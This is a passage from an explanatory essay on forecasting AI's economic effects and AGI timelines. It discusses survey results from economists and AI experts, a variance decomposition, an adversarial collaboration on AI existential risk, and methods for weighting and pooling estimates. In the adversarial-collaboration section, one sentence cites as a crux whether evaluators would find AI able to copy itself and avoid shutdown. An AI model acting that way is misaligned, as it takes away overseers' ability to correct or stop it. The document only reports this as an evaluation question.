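The probabilities are averages, and the growth rates are medians. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the average probabilities for all four groups. Economists and AI experts gave almost the same probability of substantial progress, but AI experts expected that progress to have a much larger effect by mid-century.

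The structure lets a reader change one part of the forecast and keep the rest. Economists' average probabilities were 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14.0% for rapid. Their median forecasts of annual growth from 2025 through 2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the same order. Weighting each growth rate by its probability gives

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

This matches the 2.5% that economists gave with no assumption about AI, though the rule is exact only for means, so medians needn't match this closely. A reader who raises the probability of rapid progress to 50% and accepts the economists' growth rates gets 2.8%. A reader who keeps the probability at 14% but believes rapid progress means growth of 30% a year gets 6.2%. For anyone who starts from the economists' view, revising the effects of AI therefore changes the forecast far more than revising the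 pace of progress.

Even if AI progressed rapidly, the median economist expected changes that had historical precedents. The share of adults in the labour force would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households would own 80% of the wealth, as they last did in the late 1930s. No group's median came near the tenfold rise in growth that some writers use to define transformative AI. Assuming rapid progress, the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that growth would exceed 9.3% a year in the late 2040s.

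These answers seem to conflict with those of LEAP's experts, who gave an average probability of 35% that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. LEAP's members gave similar growth forecasts to the economists when they took a shorter version of the economists' survey in February 2026, so they aren't simply more optimistic about growth. One explanation is that respondents can imagine AI transforming society without much effect on measured GDP. A reader comparing the two results should decide whether they care about social transformation or GDP growth before averaging any estimates.

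### Checking whether the answers fit together

When a survey asks for several linked forecasts, its organisers can check them for contradictions. If a respondent expects growth of 2% with slow progress, 3% with moderate and 4% with rapid, their forecast with no assumption about progress must be between 2% and 4%. Karger and colleagues flagged answers that broke this rule, and others that were merely odd, such as a forecast that changed direction between scenarios. They invited economists, AI experts and superforecasters to revise flagged answers or confirm that they meant them. If a respondent left a contradiction in place, the researchers dropped that respondent's forecasts for that outcome.

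The checks changed the results only slightly. For example, economists' median forecast for growth to 2030 in the rapid scenario fell from 3.5% to 3.3%. The checks are still useful because they caught some misreadings and typing mistakes that would have stayed in the data from a short web survey. But they can't show that a forecast is right, since someone who expects 2.5% growth in every scenario would pass them all.

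Respondents may also have agreed because the survey prominently displayed past growth rates, rather than because of their views on AI. Karger and colleagues suggest that people may have stayed too close to those rates. An experiment could test this by hiding the chart of past rates from a random half of respondents and comparing the answers.

### Disagreement about pace and about effects

Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether people disagree about the economy because they disagree about how fast AI will improve or because they disagree about what better AI will do. They fitted a distribution to each respondent's growth forecasts and pooled the distributions with an arithmetic mean. They then split the variance of the pooled distribution into four parts. For economists' forecasts of growth from 2025 through 2029, the shares were:

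| Source of variance | Growth within a scenario | Which scenario happens |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 78.7% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists | 16.1% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance came from uncertainty that individual economists expressed. Disagreement between economists accounted for 16.4%, and nearly all of it was about how the economy would perform in a given scenario. The result was similar for employment and inequality. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects made up 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about pace 0.2%.

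The 0.3% is so small partly because of how the calculation works. Disagreement about which scenario will happen contributes

(difference in average growth between scenarios)² × (variance of the economists' probabilities)

The published shares imply that the economists' average growth forecast was about one percentage point higher with rapid AI progress than without it, and that their probabilities of rapid progress had a standard deviation of about eight points. Eight per cent of one point is 0.08 points of growth, which is small compared with the total standard deviation of 1.5. If these economists had expected rapid progress to bring 30% growth, the same differences over its probability would have accounted for most of their disagreement about growth. The finding therefore applies to people who expect modest effects in every scenario, and doesn't show that the pace of AI is unimportant.

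The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as a single scenario. A quarter of economists gave slow progress a probability of 17% or less and a quarter gave it 60% or more, and the published split counts the effect of that difference as disagreement about the economy. The effect seems small, though. Median growth in the two scenarios differed by 0.6 points, and a rough calculation from the spread of answers suggests that counting it as disagreement about pace instead would raise the share for pace from 0.3% to about 2%, which is still far less than the share for effects.

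Respondents may also have imagined different things when they read the same scenario. The "rapid" scenario combined AI that outperforms people at cognitive work with robots able to work in any home or factory. Someone who pictured only the cognitive AI would expect less growth, and would appear to disagree about economics. Karger and colleagues checked the written explanations for this problem and concluded that it was limited. They found that people who departed from the scenario usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster cognitive progress and slower robotics.

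Karger and colleagues present their result as evidence against Cunningham's 2025 argument that forecasters disagree mainly about AI and hardly at all about economics. Both may be right, but about different people. Cunningham's argument also covers people in the AI industry who expect far faster progress than the survey's rapid scenario, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include such people. Disagreements about both the pace of AI progress and its economic effects probably help explain why the AI Futures Project's estimates differ from those in a survey of economists.

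In explaining their forecasts, many economists pointed to the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, some of the respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs before 2030. Evidence on whether AI is speeding up science outside computing would therefore be more relevant to this disagreement than another coding benchmark.

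### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views agree on what they disagree about and what evidence would settle the dispute, then gather that evidence together. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with pioneering the approach, out of frustration with academic opponents who talked past one another.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. It followed the Persuasion Tournament, in which months of discussion had failed to bring the forecasts of experts and superforecasters closer together. The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The concerned participants were all domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in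 the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Their subject was existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Persuasion explained little of even this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention AI risk had received since the release of GPT-4.

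Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

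A short calculation shows why near-term questions can be so unhelpful. Suppose a concerned person gives a 25% chance of catastrophe and a sceptic gives 1%, and both see a 20% chance that evaluators will find some dangerous ability. If they find it, the estimates become 33% and 3%. If they don't, the estimates become 23% and 0.5%. The expected gap afterwards is

0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 22.5 = 24 points

which is exactly the gap today. When two people give a question the same chance of a "yes", its answer can't be expected to narrow their gap, unless it might make them change places. Good cruxes are therefore questions on which the two sides expect different answers. In the Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term AI developments, so such questions were probably hard to find.

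The two groups also agreed about how capable AI would become, which matters more for forecasting transformative AI than for forecasting catastrophe. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But their median dates for when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future were far apart, at 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Their probabilities of at least one severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

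Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to broader habits of thought. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and started from cases where the arrival of a more intelligent species had led to the extinction of others. These differences would affect how someone judges a long scenario estimate even before they look at its inputs.

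The project chose its 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how common these views are. It does suggest that two forecasters' estimates won't necessarily converge just because they talk to each other.

### Conditional trees

Conditional trees, another of the institute's methods, arrange informative questions in a sequence that leads to the final event. A forecaster gives a probability for each answer, given the answers before it, and then a probability of the event at the end of each path. A tree resembles a staged estimate but also includes the branches where a stage fails, so it covers other ways the event could happen.

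The invented panellist and modeller above already have a small tree with one question, whether AI can do all AI research by 2030. If it can, they give AGI by 2039 probabilities of 35% and 70%. If it can't, they give 10% and 20%. Taking 60% as the average of their probabilities for a "yes", the expected gap in 2030 is

0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 10 = 25 points

compared with 40 today. This question is useful because the two disagree about its answer as well as about what would follow from it.

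In the same tree, settling one question may not be enough to resolve the disagreement. If AI can do all AI research by 2030, the forecasters' estimates will still be 35 points apart, almost as far as now. They would then need a second question for that branch, such as whether AI can master medicine or management without years of data from those fields. The tree could also include a question about government restrictions. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind because an official who sees only a 20% estimate learns little about whether a policy would change that probability.

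A tree with ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 paths, too many for anyone to think through carefully. It makes sense to start with the two or three questions on which forecasters differ most and to ignore branches that would hardly change the final probability.

### How independent the sources are

A survey and a scenario estimate can seem more trustworthy when they agree. Sarma and colleagues report that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They argue that this consistency "across independent methods strengthens the signal", but note that all the methods have serious limitations.

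The methods differ but are hardly independent. Survey respondents and modellers saw the same release of ChatGPT and the same benchmark results, and they read each other's work. Karnofsky consulted Müller and Bostrom's survey before making his own forecast, Davidson took his model's training requirement from Cotra's, and a team in the Persuasion Tournament argued for deferring to Cotra and Metaculus. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds.

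Suppose a method is twice as likely to move towards earlier dates if AGI is close as if people are merely excited. Someone who started out thinking both explanations equally likely would be 67% confident that AGI is close after seeing one method move. Three independent moves would multiply the original odds by eight and raise that confidence to 89%. But if ChatGPT moved all three methods in the same way, the second and third would add no evidence, and the confidence should stay at 67%.

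The same problem limits the value of averaging. If two estimates have errors with the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two equally uncertain estimates halves the variance if their errors are uncorrelated, but with a correlation of 0.8 it leaves 90% of the variance, so the typical error shrinks by only about 5%. Adding more estimates of the same kind doesn't help much, because the variance can never fall below 80% of the original. Nobody has measured the correlation between surveys and scenario estimates of transformative AI, so 0.8 is only an illustration, but the shared evidence suggests that the correlation is high.

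Averaging can even make a forecast less accurate. Suppose two estimates' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and the second's errors are typically one and a half times as large as the first's. The equal-weight average then has 41% more variance than the first estimate alone, so the reader would do better to ignore the second. In practice, though, readers seldom know which estimate is more accurate.

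Sarma and colleagues' argument has some merit, because when a survey and a model agree, their result is less likely to come from an error specific to one of them, such as a framing effect in the survey or a coding error in the model. But their agreement is not evidence against an error they share, such as taking high benchmark scores as a sign that AI can do real work.

A reader can judge how much two sources overlap by asking how each would change if a particular piece of evidence were wrong. If METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic were far too high, the AI Futures Project's November forecasts would move substantially later. AI Impacts' latest survey figures would not change, because its respondents answered in December 2024. The survey is therefore more independent of the project's forecasts, but only because it leaves out two years of evidence.

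### Combining what remains

Once the reader has aligned two estimates and can't resolve the rest of the gap, they can pool them with the same rules that apply to survey answers. The choice of rule matters little for moderate figures and a great deal for extreme ones:

| Survey | Scenario estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 38% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 15% | 4% |
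| 30% | 2.8% | 16% | 10% |

The two-point difference in the first row is too small to matter. In the second row, which pairs a 30% survey answer with the ten-stage estimate of 0.4%, one rule gives a probability almost four times as high as the other does.

The third row shows the effect of revising the stage probabilities before pooling. Raising the first three of the ten, for which the original arguments look dated, increases the estimate from 0.4% to 2.8%. The geometric mean of odds then rises from 4% to 10%, while the arithmetic mean hardly changes. A reader who can find such a correction should make it before considering the pooling rule.

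If the gap still can't be explained, the arithmetic mean is the safer way to combine an estimate as low as 0.4% with higher ones, because multiplying ten cautious guesses can produce a tiny number by accident. The geometric mean would be more reasonable if the low estimate rested on strong evidence that one particular stage will fail.

Both rules give an estimate between the two inputs, which isn't always right. Suppose two forecasters start from a 50% chance, find separate evidence, and each arrive at 80%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they multiply the odds by 16 and justify 94%. The average, 80%, is too low because it doesn't combine the evidence. Karger and colleagues cite work showing more generally that averaging well-calibrated forecasts produces a badly calibrated one. But if the two forecasters had read the same evidence, 80% would be correct. Surveys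 and scenario estimates share so much evidence that a reader has little reason to choose a probability outside the range between them.

### Changing the weights

Equal weights are a starting point for someone who has no reason to prefer either source. When an event that both sources forecast is resolved, each weight should be multiplied by the probability that its source gave to what happened. If one source gave 60% and the other 14%, the first source's new weight is

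(0.5 × 60) / (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 14) = 81%

and the second's is 19%. If the first source also gives transformative AI a 60% chance by some year and the second gives it 20%, the combined probability rises from 40% to 52%.

This works well only if one of the sources has the right account of AI progress and the event tests the difference between them. Four such independent results would raise the first source's weight to 99.7%. If all four depended on how quickly language models learned to reason, as in the Persuasion Tournament, the weight should stay much closer to 81%.

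Readers can also discount a short-range result because it is weak evidence about dates decades away. One simple method is to weight the forecasts by the square root of the ratio between the two probabilities. The ratio of 60 to 14 is about 4.3 and its square root is about 2.1, so the weights become 67% and 33%. The square root is arbitrary, but using the full ratio would mean assuming that skill at forecasting next year's test scores carries over completely to forecasting the transformation of society.

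### When to report a range

If two estimates concern different events and nobody can convert one into the other, their average is not the probability of any event. The reader should report both estimates, along with the definition of the event each one forecasts.

Giving a range is also more honest when there is no sensible basis for weights. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* describes the view that averaging the beliefs of experts who disagree may overstate precision, and that a set of probabilities represents their disagreement better. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, illustrates a related proposal with a die. One side certainly has a star, two don't, and the other three are hidden. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which CSET calls belief, and at most 4/6, which it calls plausibility.

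A reader might put 25% of their weight on accounts that imply transformative AI will arrive by 2040, 35% on accounts that imply it won't, and 40% on accounts they can't evaluate. Belief would then be 25%, and plausibility, which adds the 40% they can't evaluate, would be 65%. Reporting both shows how much the reader doesn't know, whereas a single figure of 45% would look the same as a confident estimate.

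Whether the range is good enough depends on the decision. Suppose the estimates are 20% and 60%. Both justify a precaution that is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, and neither justifies one that needs 70%, so combining them would not change either decision. If the precaution needs 40%, only the higher estimate justifies it, and the planner has to choose how to weight the estimates, pay for better evidence or wait.

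Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should debate precise probabilities less and prepare for scenarios that are plausible and serious, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan. This is good advice for cheap preparations. But expensive preparations compete for the same money, so planners still have to decide which scenario to fund first, even if they won't say which is more likely.

Waiting is easier to defend if the planner decides in advance what would end it. Sarma and colleagues suggest two possible triggers for revising the assumptions behind long timelines: AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. A planner using the 20% and 60% estimates could write down how much each trigger would change the weight given to each estimate, before knowing which one the evidence will support.
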